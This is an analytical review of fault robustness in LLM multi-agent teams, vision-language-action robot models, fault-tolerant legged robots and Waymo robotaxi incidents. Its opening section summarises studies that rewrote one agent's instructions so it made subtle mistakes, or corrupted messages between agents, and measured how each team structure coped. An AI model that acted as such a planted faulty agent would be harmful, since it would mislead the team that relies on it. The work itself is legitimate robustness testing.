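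### Two rankings of agent teams

Some architectures divide work among several language-model agents that message each other. Two studies of such teams reached nearly opposite conclusions about which structure is most robust.

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025, first released in 2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues made one agent in each team faulty. They either rewrote its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or corrupted a fifth of the lines or sentences in its messages. The average score fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat teams and 23.7 in linear teams. The three team structures ranked in the same order with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and with both ways of introducing errors. The paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1 and 9.2 percent for hierarchical teams, which is hard to reconcile with the 5.5-point figure.

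In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interfered with the messages between agents but left the agents themselves intact. Messages got lost or arrived late, incomplete, outdated or corrupted. In 15,882 runs with a fault, flat teams succeeded 53.0 percent of the time, sequential teams 3.3 percent and hierarchical teams 3.2 percent.

The hierarchical structure was therefore the best in one study and the worst in the other. Systems with the same label are wired very differently. For each of Huang and colleagues' structures, the table gives one of its two systems as an example.

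| Team | Wiring | Routes from the work to the final decision | Result with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, linear | Analyst → coder → tester | One | 23.7 points lost |
| Huang and colleagues, flat | User agent ⇄ assistant | One, with a reviewer | 10.5 points lost |
| Huang and colleagues, hierarchical | Debater ⇄ debater, and both → judge | Two | 5.5 points lost |
| Zhou and colleagues, sequential | Planner → worker → verifier → decision | One | 3.3% success |
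| Zhou and colleagues, hierarchical | Supervisor ⇄ worker | One | 3.2% success |
| Zhou and colleagues, flat | As in sequential, plus worker → decision | Two | 53.0% success |

In both studies, the best team was the one in which evidence could reach the final decision by two routes. The judge in Huang and colleagues' hierarchical team receives two answers to the same problem, so it still has a good answer if one debater is faulty. Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical team is really a short chain, because its supervisor has only one worker. If that worker's report is lost, the supervisor has no evidence to use.

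### Testing the explanation

If the second route explains the flat team's advantage, the advantage should disappear when a fault occurs before the routes separate. Zhou and colleagues' data fit this prediction. When the request to the worker or the result of the worker's tool was lost, the flat team performed within 0.7 points of the others. When the worker's report was lost on its way to the verifier, the flat team did about 66.5 points better, because a copy still reached the decision directly.

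A smaller experiment blocked the routes one at a time. The flat team succeeded in all 18 runs when the fault affected only the main path, but in none when it also affected the direct path. The team's flat structure can't explain this difference, since it was the same in both cases.

Querying the source again can replace a second route. In one group of tasks, the worker could query a website repeatedly, and 110 sequential and hierarchical runs lost a tool result. The worker later obtained another table of data in 82 of these runs, of which 74 succeeded. All 28 runs in which it did not obtain another table failed.

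The evidence from Huang and colleagues is less direct. They offer much the same explanation for the success of hierarchical teams, but they didn't test it by removing a debater or adding a second coder to a linear team. Their six systems also differed in framework, prompts and number of agents, which ranged from two to five. One linear system and one flat system did only code generation, the task that suffered most from errors, so the averages may make linear and flat structures look weaker than they are. The main experiment also never made the judge faulty, and two good answers may not help if the judge fails.

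Two other results from the study still fit the explanation. Errors did more harm in agents that gave instructions than in agents that carried them out, just as faults before the split do more harm than faults after it. The researchers also repaired a linear team by adding an agent that checked every message and by telling the other agents to challenge mistakes. With a faulty coder, the team's success rate rose from 43.3 to 75.0 percent, compared with 76.2 percent without faults. The repair probably worked because an agent that can read a programming problem can also solve it again. In Zhou and colleagues' teams, only the worker could collect the evidence, which may be why losing a message did so much more damage.

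### What the 53 percent depends on

The gap between 53 and 3 percent is partly due to where Zhou and colleagues put the faults. Five of their six fault conditions affected the worker's report, the only place where the second route helps. The direct path also carried a copy of the report from before the fault, so, as in Alpha, the fault could not affect part of one design. If the lost messages had been spread evenly over the three locations, the flat team's advantage would have been about 22 percentage points.

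The grading was also strict. Some tasks required a correct final answer supported by the expected evidence. One run gave the correct answer but counted as a failure because three pieces of evidence were missing.

Even so, architecture mattered more than the choice of model in this experiment. On a matched set of faults, changing the model rescued 0.2 to 4.5 percent of failed runs, while changing to the flat structure rescued 19.3 to 27.0 percent. The three models were DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models. A much stronger model might narrow the gap, but no model can recover evidence that it never received and has no way to collect again.

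### Why a second copy is not always a second source

The flat structure barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6 percent of sequential runs and 16.6 percent of flat runs. Because the flat team had far fewer failures overall, about half of them were silent. Failures caused by incomplete messages were the most likely to be silent, at 76.2 percent, because the messages were still readable and the verifier often accepted them.

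Retrying doesn't solve this either. Chen and colleagues gave Claude models a chain of calculations and inserted different faults. When a tool failed, the models did the arithmetic themselves and always recovered, but when an earlier result was wrong, they used it and the error spread to later steps. Retrying while the wrong figure was still there reproduced the mistake.

Zhou and colleagues had more success with a check that looked for missing or inconsistent evidence and then collected it again from the source. It raised the sequential team from 0 to 18 successes in 18 runs when the new evidence arrived intact, but the team had no successes when the same fault also corrupted the new evidence. If the Monday agent receives only half the sales records because the sender has only that half, asking for the same message again won't help. The agent needs some way to notice that half the records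 are missing, and then a new query to the database.

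## Tests on robots with altered scenes or damaged bodies

A robot's design conditions include the position of its cameras and the strength of its motors. In the simulated arms of AEROS and Alpha, skills failed and plans arrived damaged, but the cameras and motors kept working. Other experimenters have moved cameras, dimmed lights, locked joints and removed legs. They did most of this in simulation, where trials take few resources and can't damage any hardware, so results from physical robots are rarer and usually come from far fewer trials.

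### Moving the camera

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup", and outputs movements for a robot arm. It learns mainly from recordings of successful attempts. The usual test is LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks on which the best open models succeed more than 95 percent of the time.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these models, changing one thing at a time. The last two columns compare the model OpenVLA-OFT with a version that has only a fixed camera facing the scene and no camera on the arm's wrist.

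| What changed | Average of ten models | OpenVLA-OFT | Same model, no wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.6% | 97.1% | 95.3% |
| Background | 67.5% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Wording of the instruction | 65.3% | 81.5% | 73.2% |
| Lighting | 61.0% | 85.8% | 68.2% |
| Layout of the objects | 60.9% | 77.1% | 72.3% |
| Image quality | 50.8% | 76.7% | 51.4% |
| Arm's starting position | 30.5% | 37.2% | 43.7% |
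| Position of the fixed camera | 28.5% | 59.7% | 16.8% |

Several models' success rates fell from about 95 percent to below 30 percent when the camera or the arm's starting position changed. The success rate of π0, a popular model, fell from 94.2 percent to 15.8 percent when the camera changed and to 6.6 percent when the arm's starting position changed.

Some of these changes doubled the camera's distance or swung it far around the scene, though Fei and colleagues call them modest. *M-WAM* (2026) reports that a smaller change, raising the cameras by 5 centimetres in another simulator, lowered other models' scores by 39 to 57 percentage points. The paper's own model lost only 6.6 points, but the experimenters recalculated its camera calibration after the move, which probably wouldn't happen if somebody bumped a camera in a warehouse.

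The wrist camera moves with the arm, so shifting the fixed camera doesn't affect its view. Fei and colleagues also replaced the fixed camera's picture with a black image, as if the camera had failed. Three models with wrist cameras still succeeded 43 to 67 percent of the time. When both pictures were black, success rates were close to zero. The wrist camera did not help when the arm started from an unusual position.

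Training on varied scenes helped with some changes much more than others. After Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings from altered scenes, its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent, but with an unusual starting position it rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent. The training scenes had the same kinds of changes as the test, so these gains are little evidence of how the model would handle unforeseen kinds of change. Pairs of changes also lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate more than multiplying their separate effects would predict.

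### Remembered positions and ignored instructions

OpenVLA-OFT lost fairly little performance when the wording of its instructions changed, but tests by Fei and colleagues suggest that it often ignored the instructions. When they left the instruction blank, the model did about as well as before on one group of tasks, and it did significantly worse only on the group with the longest tasks. When they kept the scene the same but asked for a different object, such as the tomato sauce instead of the soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

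Like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, the arm still moves competently, but toward the goal that its training scenes always had. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) found a similar pattern with object positions. When another object stood in the target's usual position, success rates collapsed, and models often reached for that position anyway. Distractors with the target's colour or shape misled them less.

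Language does have some effect on the models' actions. Changes in wording lowered the average of the ten models by 25 points, and in *LIBERO-MOR*, adding a single irrelevant clause to the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success almost to zero. The model probably learned to associate familiar sentences with familiar scenes, which would explain why a blank instruction does little harm but an unfamiliar sentence can do a lot.

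### Newer models

Models have improved since then. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer ones on the LIBERO-Plus changes, with three complete runs each. The "all changes" column excludes changes in wording, which the paper measured with a separate set of paraphrased instructions.

| Model | Familiar tasks | All changes | Camera moved | Starting position | Instruction paraphrased |
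|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 85.3% | 70.6% | 75.1% | 71.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.6% | 80.5% | 72.7% | 52.6% | 70.5% |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9% | 78.8% | 57.0% | 68.4% | 82.2% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9% | 75.1% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 74.3% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1% | 73.9% | 40.2% | 55.6% | 75.7% |
| FastWAM | 96.6% | 70.7% | 44.7% | 72.0% | 51.2% |

π0.5, the successor to π0, succeeded about 71 percent of the time with a moved camera and 75 percent from an unusual starting position. These two changes are still the most harmful, with averages of about 58 and 60 percent over the six models, while changes in lighting left 95 percent. A likely reason is that new lighting changes only how the scene looks, whereas a new camera position changes which movement goes with which picture.

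Cosmos Policy and FastWAM both use learned video prediction, a form of explicit world model, but they came second and last on the changed tasks. Such prediction therefore does not guarantee robustness. These results don't show whether it helps, because the six models also differ in size and training data. The results for Cosmos Policy, UnifoLM-VLA-0 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 are provisional, because Wang and colleagues have not confirmed that those runs fully followed the standard procedure.

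The models' rankings on familiar and changed tasks had a weak negative correlation of −0.37. All six baselines lie within 1.6 points of each other, so their order is partly chance, and the result does not contradict the earlier finding that baseline success is a good first guess at success on changed tasks. Across the seven models in LIBERO-MOR, whose baselines range from 79 to 97 percent, the correlation between familiar and changed success is about 0.86. Much of that correlation comes from one model, UniVLA, which was the weakest on both.

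The best recent scores on LIBERO-Plus are higher still. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) describes an agent that learns how to do each step from a recorded demonstration, then finds the objects in its own camera images. This raised success from 86.7 to 95.8 percent. Judging by the percentages, the test used only about 120 tasks, compared with 10,030 in the full benchmark, so a gain of 18 points under changed lighting comes from about three tasks. Separating how to do a step from where the objects are is still promising, because moving the camera changes where the agent finds an object but not what it has to do with it.

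### Covered lenses and late commands

LIBERO-MOR tests robots under 22 changes, which affect the cameras, the instruction, the arm's position readings, the commands to the motors and the objects. Two models with similar success rates in normal runs differed more under these changes. AVA-VLA succeeded in 95.0 percent of normal runs and CogACT in 94.0 percent, a difference of two runs in 200. Over 13,200 changed runs each, AVA-VLA's success rate fell to 49.7 percent and CogACT's to 58.3 percent. Irrelevant clauses in the instruction, which made AVA-VLA fail almost every time, probably explain about three points of this nine-point gap.

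The next table gives the retained share for some of the changes, averaged over the seven models and three levels of severity.

| Change | Average retained share | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the picture covered | 32.7% | 22.8–44.2% |
| Wrong readings of the gripper's position | 39.1% | 29.3–50.7% |
| Motion blur | 45.9% | 2.3–68.6% |
| Delayed commands | 47.7% | 42.3–58.8% |
| Irrelevant clauses in the instruction | 48.5% | 0.4–71.7% |

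Covering 10 to 40 percent of the picture did the most harm, and every model lost more than half its success. Delaying commands by one to five time steps also hurt every model, and at the longest delay the models kept between 16 and 45 percent of their normal success. Losing 5 to 20 percent of the commands did less damage, and the models kept an average of 70.2 percent. When a command is lost, the arm briefly does nothing and can then continue from where it is, but a late command moves the arm from a different position than the one the model calculated it for.

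The models also differ in how gradually they fail. With mild, medium and strong blur, π0.5 kept 67.0, 35.6 and 0.5 percent of its normal success rate, while TBD-VLA kept about 68 percent each time. Oddly, strong blur reduced TBD-VLA's success no more than mild blur did. Part of its loss may therefore come from something else in the test set-up, which is a reason to trust the comparisons between models more than the exact percentages.

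### Altered scenes on physical robots

All these figures come from simulation. Tests on physical arms are much smaller, but they also show that the effect of a change depends on the task. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trained models with pictures from several camera positions and tested them from a new one. The robot hung headphones on a stand in 5 of 30 attempts after ordinary training, and in 14 of 30 after training that taught the model to choose the same action from different viewpoints. The second method succeeded in all 30 attempts at moving a laptop lid, which is larger and needs less precise alignment.

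*ActGaze* (2026) tested a robot that assembles LEGO bricks. With extra bricks scattered around the target, a method for keeping the model's attention on the relevant area raised success from 13 to 15 attempts out of 20. A difference at least this large would occur about half the time even if the method had no effect. Under a strong lamp, the robot succeeded in 11 attempts both with and without the method. Lighting did little harm to the newer models in simulation, but a simulated lamp may not accurately reproduce glare in a physical camera.

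### Robot arms with a faulty joint

A damaged robot may be unable to make a movement even when the model chooses the right one. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (Jo, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested the model π0.5 on a simulated arm with seven joints. With one joint locked, average success fell from 96.6 to 48.4 percent. Success was still 86.9 percent when the locked joint was one near the gripper, but it fell to zero when it was a joint that mainly raises and lowers the arm.

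Some of those tasks were probably impossible, so the average understates how robust the model is. To avoid this problem, Jo and colleagues also made the joints stiffer without limiting their range of motion, so the arm could still reach every position it needed. When they raised a joint's friction by a factor of 150, average success was 61.4 percent.

Knowing which joint was faulty did not help by itself. Jo and colleagues told a standard geometric method which joint was locked, and it adjusted each movement to bring the gripper as close as possible to the position π0.5 specified. Success was 46.8 percent, slightly lower than without the correction. The method corrected each step separately, so small errors still accumulated until the arm was in positions unlike those in the training data. Even when a locked joint started working again, the arm often could not finish the task, and longer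 faults did more harm.

A version of π0.5 trained to cope with noisy commands did no better with a locked joint (47.5 percent). Adding a small network that corrects the arm's movements based on how the joints have recently responded raised the average to 55.2 percent.

### Searching for a gait that works

An older approach doesn't identify the fault at all. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, had a damaged robot try different ways of walking until one worked. Their robot had six legs and 18 motors, and 36 numbers described each gait. A blind search over 36 numbers would take far too long, so they did most of the work in advance:

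1. They sorted gaits by how much of the time each leg touches the ground, with five possible values per leg. That gives 5⁶, or 15,625, types of gait.
2. In a simulation of the undamaged robot, a program repeatedly picked a gait, altered it at random and measured its speed. It kept the new gait if it was the fastest of its type so far. After 40 million repetitions, the resulting map held the best gait found for about 13,000 types.
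3. When the physical robot slows down, it selects a gait from the map. It favours gaits with a high estimated speed, but also those whose estimates are uncertain.
4. It walks with that gait for a few seconds and measures its actual speed with a camera.
5. It corrects its estimates for that gait and for similar ones, then chooses again.
6. It stops when a gait it has tried reaches more than 90 percent of the highest speed it still expects from any gait.

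The correction in step 5 lets one trial rule out a whole family of gaits. After the first trial, and ignoring measurement noise, the new estimate for any gait is

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (measured speed − expected speed of the gait tried)

Here *k* is the similarity between the two gaits, from 1 for the same gait to nearly 0 for a very different one. Suppose the robot's estimate for gait A is 0.32 metres per second, but the gait reaches only 0.10, a shortfall of 0.22. Gait B is similar to A (*k* = 0.8), so its estimate falls from 0.31 to about 0.13. Gait C hardly uses the broken leg and is very different from A (*k* = 0.1), so its estimate falls only from 0.28 to about 0.26. The robot therefore tries C next. If C reaches 0.25 and no other gait has an estimate above 0.27, the robot stops searching.

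Cully and colleagues ran 240 trials of the whole procedure on the physical robot, 40 for each condition. They compared the procedure with a standard hand-designed gait. The speeds are medians in metres per second, and the last column divides the speed after the search by the undamaged robot's speed of 0.32.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | After the search | Share of undamaged speed |
|---|---|---|---|
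| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 | – |
| One leg half its length | 0.04 | 0.24 | 75% |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 | 69% |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 | 53% |
| Makeshift repair of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 | 94% |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot typically needed 8 attempts and 66 seconds. The slowest 5 percent of searches took more than 134 seconds. The method also worked on a physical eight-jointed arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. Across 14 combinations of stuck and misaligned joints, it usually found a solution in less than 30 seconds and fewer than 10 attempts.

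The hand-designed gait never adapts, so beating it shows only that adapting is better than not adapting. A stronger comparison removed the map and searched directly over the 36 numbers. That search found no working gaits, which is good evidence that the map was essential. Computing the map takes about two weeks, but this is necessary only once for each robot design.

The search measures only the robot's speed, so it proceeds the same way whatever caused a slowdown. Cully and colleagues also used it on sloping ground, a change in the environment rather than damage to the robot.

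### Training on a list of failures

More recent methods move the learning into simulation, so that the robot can react without experimenting. Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, trained a controller for the Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, to handle four conditions: no fault, a failed front leg, a failed hind leg and two failed hind legs. Each condition has its own network, called an expert, which controls how the robot moves. Another network identifies the condition from the robot's recent movements and switches on the matching expert.

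They compared this mixture of experts with a single network that had to learn all four ways of walking. On 8,192 simulated robots, the two did about equally well without a fault. The experts did better with each fault, and their advantage was largest when both hind legs were disabled and the robot had to drag itself along by its front legs. Even experts with layers a quarter as wide did about as well as the full-sized single network. Using separate experts seems to help most when the faults call for very different movements.

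However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting. The four experts together have far more parameters than the single network, although only one runs at a time. Turrisi and colleagues also don't list the diagnosis among the controller's inputs, so the experts may have benefited from the diagnosis as well as from specialising. The score was total training reward, which combines speed, posture, energy use and other goals, so it can't be converted into a success rate.

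The test on the physical robot was a demonstration with no competing controller for comparison. The robot crossed rocky ground with all legs working, returned over flat ground with both hind legs switched off, and crossed the rocks again on three legs.

This approach requires more computation as the list of faults grows. Turrisi and colleagues trained on 16,384 simulated robots at once, about 4,096 for each condition. The Go2 has 12 leg motors, so preparing an expert for every failure of one or two motors would mean covering 12 + 66 = 78 faults, plus the healthy condition. Dividing the same number of simulated robots among these 79 conditions would leave about 207 for each.

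### Inferring the fault from recent movement

A single network can also learn to adjust to a fault without explicitly identifying it. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained such a controller for Kyon, a 68-kilogram four-legged robot. During training in simulation, one randomly chosen motor loses power at a random moment. A second network, used only in training, receives the identity of the failed motor as input. Without that information, the controller learns to reproduce the second network's internal summary of the situation from recent sensor readings.

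Adding one earlier reading to the current one brought the largest improvement, and further readings added little. This fits the theorem that an agent needs memory to handle an unannounced change, and shows that the memory can be short when the body reacts to the fault at once. A walking robot already tests all its motors by walking, whereas the ForkWorld agent had to try one arm of the corridor first.

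The controller also adjusts how often the robot steps. Gravina and colleagues argue that a heavy robot can't recover with quick corrective steps as a small one can. In simulation, the robot climbed stairs after losing a hip motor and crossed ramps of up to 13 degrees after losing a knee motor. It often switched to three legs when the knee motor failed, but could still get some use from the leg when the hip motor failed. The team tested the physical robot only on flat ground because it had no system for measuring the terrain.

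*FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) measures the benefit of fault information on a simulated Go2 with an arm on its back. The system identifies the failed joint within about 0.05 seconds and limits how far the body leans toward the damaged leg when the arm reaches for something. With a completely dead motor, the robot stayed upright in 80.8 percent of trials, averaged over six joints. This fell to 52.5 percent when the leg controller didn't receive the fault information, and to 70.3 percent without the limit on leaning. An earlier controller with no protection against faults kept the robot upright in 29.4 percent of trials. The physical robot, with a failed hip joint, also picked up and placed an object.

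These robots met the same kinds of fault in testing as in training. Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues (2026), in *CAPABLE*, went further by leaving one joint of a simulated arm out of all fault training. Their method compares each joint's movement with the command it received and estimates what the joint can still do. It uses the same small network for all seven joints, so a pattern learned on one joint can help it recognise a fault in another. With the left-out joint locked, success rose from 24.8 to 59.3 percent over 28 tasks. A network of the same size that took in the whole arm's history at once reached about 42 percent. The method therefore copes with a familiar kind of fault in a joint that had none during training. They also demonstrated recovery on a physical arm, but software held the joints still and the arm was not mechanically damaged.

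### What each strategy needs

| Strategy | What it needs | Where it fails | Physical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for listed faults | Practice with every fault on the list and a reliable diagnosis | The fault is not on the list, or the diagnosis is wrong | Go2: one demonstration with two kinds of leg failure |
| Infer the fault | Sensors that show how the body responds, and practice with varied faults | The fault leaves no trace in the readings or is unlike those in training | Kyon on flat ground, Go2 with an arm, arm with software locks |
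| Search for what works | A varied map of movements, a way to measure success, and time for trials | A failed trial does harm, or no movement in the map works | Six-legged robot: 240 runs. Arm: 14 kinds of damage |

The strategies overlap, since a controller with a list of experts still has to infer which one to use. In practice, they differ mainly in how long they take. A four-legged robot that loses a knee motor on the stairs may fall within a second, so it can't spend a minute experimenting. Cully and colleagues' robot had six legs and moved slowly over a laboratory floor, where a bad gait wasted only a few seconds. A 68-kilogram robot could damage itself or injure somebody during the same search.

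Searching works better when the damage is unusual. If a leg is cut to half its length, its motors still follow every command, so a controller that checks for unresponsive motors might find nothing wrong. The search would still work because it responds to the drop in walking speed. A robot could combine the two by using fast inference to stay upright, then searching for a better gait once it is somewhere safe.

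Every score in these tests rewards a robot for continuing its task. Khoshnazar and colleagues point out that robots are usually halted as soon as they detect a fault, which is safe but expensive if repairs are slow or the robot is hard to reach. Continuing is clearly better on another planet, but a kitchen arm with a locked joint that succeeds 59 percent of the time fails the other 41 percent, possibly while holding something hot. None of the success rates distinguishes an arm that drops a pan from one that puts it down and stops.

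## The record of driverless cars in unusual conditions

Driverless cars also have to choose between continuing and stopping, but on public streets and in fleets of thousands. Waymo, a sister company of Google, provides more than half a million robotaxi rides a week. Its cars have encountered a power cut, floods and roadworks in regular service rather than in experiments, so the evidence consists of company statements, recall filings and news reports.

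### Ordinary driving

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

An independent study of earlier driving supports the same conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024. The cars had 64 crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, 68 percent fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco, where most of the episodes below took place.

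These averages are weak evidence of how the cars perform in unusual conditions. Suppose that one mile in a thousand is unusual, and that in those miles the cars crash five times as often as the average human driver. Those miles would raise the cars' overall crash rate only from 18 percent of the human rate to about 18.5 percent. The averages also omit cars that block a street without crashing. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cautions in Sataua's article that Waymo keeps changing its software, so much of the mileage behind the averages may come from versions no longer in use.

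### The power cut of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, 2025).

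Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the delays to a backlog of requests to remote staff. The software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm its choice. With so many signals out, these requests came faster than the staff could answer them, and some cars waited in the road for a reply.

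Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time it paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves. Its longer-term remedy was to send cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark signals "more decisively".

A car that requests fewer remote checks blocks fewer streets, but it also makes more decisions without human review. Waymo's account doesn't include how often a remote worker's answer changed what the car did, so it is hard to tell how much the checks improved safety. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the outage, which is plausible because human drivers were stuck too.

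### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car needs a safe way to end a trip it can't finish. Engineers call the resulting state a minimal risk condition. It is normally a stop, ideally somewhere out of the way, such as a parking space or the shoulder.

How good the stop has to be is disputed. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues for a minimum standard in J3016, the document in which the engineering society SAE International defines the levels of driving automation. Waymo's cars are classed as level 4, which means the system does all the driving under certain conditions and needs no human supervision. At level 3, a person has to be ready to step in. Smith considers a car properly level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote help. If it just pauses in a lane of traffic where a human driver wouldn't,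 he thinks level 3 is arguably the better description.

The cars in the power cut requested help, which was sensible, and stayed stopped in the road until it came. A car that pulled over before requesting help would lose more time on an ordinary day, but a slow response would do less harm.

### Stranded after the fireworks

The fleet got stuck again on July 4, 2026, after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of cars stood in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a large park next to the bridge. Some ran out of power, and some stood idle so long that tow trucks had to remove them. One car with passengers drove over a lit firework, but nobody was injured.

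Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" and said it was committed to learning from the event, but did not name a specific remedy in its statement. Congestion from the bridge closure and the large crowds leaving explains why the cars were slow, but doesn't fully explain why some of them never got out.

Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicles, suggested two further causes to ABC7 San Francisco. Many people nearby had lost mobile phone service, and a car that loses its connection can't get remote help. Koopman also said that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once. Both explanations are plausible, but neither Koopman nor Waymo showed that the cars had lost their connections.

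If the crowds did overload the phone network, the car faced a new environment and a partial failure at the same time, because the crowds changed its surroundings and the overload cut off one of its data feeds when it was most likely to need it.

### When a whole fleet stops

One stopped car is usually a small problem. Other drivers go round it, and a remote worker or a recovery crew soon gets to it. If cars got stuck independently of each other, large numbers of them would hardly ever be stuck at once. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each had a one in 1,000 chance of being stuck at a given moment, the chance of ten or more being stuck at that moment would be about one in nine million.

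But the cars run the same software, so a situation that stops one will probably stop others, and a power cut puts many of them in that situation at once. Human drivers vary more at a dark traffic signal, with some waiting too long and others pushing through. A fault within the system can also stop many cars at once. TNW (2026) reports that a malfunction left more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan in April 2026.

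Remote staff also link the cars to one another, because every car that needs an answer waits for the same people. Suppose 1,000 cars share 30 assistants, and each request takes one minute. On a normal day, each car drives for two hours between requests. About eight requests arrive per minute, the assistants answer them immediately, and about eight cars are stopped at any moment.

Now suppose a power cut makes each car ask after every 20 minutes of driving. The assistants are busy all the time and release 30 cars a minute. Each of these drives for 20 minutes before it stops again, so the number of cars moving is

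30 × 20 = 600

and the other 400 are standing still. Cars need help six times as often as before, but about fifty times as many of them are stopped.

By the same calculation, only about 48 cars would be standing still if there were 60 assistants. With 30 assistants and cars that ask half as often, about 24 would be. Waymo's plan to reduce requests is therefore reasonable. But if the phone network fails, the assistants can't release any cars, and those that need an answer stay where they are. The only remedy then is for cars to be able to get out of the lane by themselves.

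Real jams can be worse than this, because stopped cars get in each other's way. Smith noticed in pictures of the power cut that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, someone may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car as a separate case. Smith also suspects that companies are bad at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which would make delays grow faster than the shortage of staff alone would explain.

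The more serious harm is to people outside the cars. A row of parked robotaxis can hold up a fire engine, even if the passengers are safe. In April 2026, California announced rules that address part of this problem (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The rules also set new standards for remote staff, according to Sierra Daily News.

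An order to stay away should work well for cars still outside the area, but it is less useful for cars already stuck inside, because they have to receive the order and have room to move.

### Flooded streets

Cars stopped during the power cut when they could have continued, but in floods they have also driven on when they should have stopped. Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, 2026), describes an empty car that came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour on April 20, 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The sensors worked, but the software responded wrongly to what they detected. Some language-model agents similarly recognise that something is odd and then carry on as before.

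On the same day, as an interim remedy, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This shrank the cars' operational design domain while the company worked on the software. SFist (2026) reports that in May Waymo suspended service altogether in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather.

A storm next tested the cars in San Francisco on November 18. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. By then one car was disabled at a crossing in the city, and another had stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manholes, according to Barmann's (2026) *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*. The car on Oak Street had stopped for the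 flood, as the car in April should have, but it blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use.

With more rain and very high tides on the way, San Francisco's mayor said on November 22 that Waymo had agreed to pause its service in the city from the next day (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). This is a form of stopping safely in which the company, not the car, recognises that conditions are outside the design. It works for storms because they are forecast, but it would not have worked for the substation fire. Pausing the service also means nobody learns whether the cars have become any better at handling floods.

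### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway failures continued for longer, and Waymo tried several remedies. The table combines two recall filings, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and a later one from November. Details of the later filing come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

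| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software from June 16 to 29 and began to return to freeways on June 25 |
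| October 1 to November 6 | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Updated the software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
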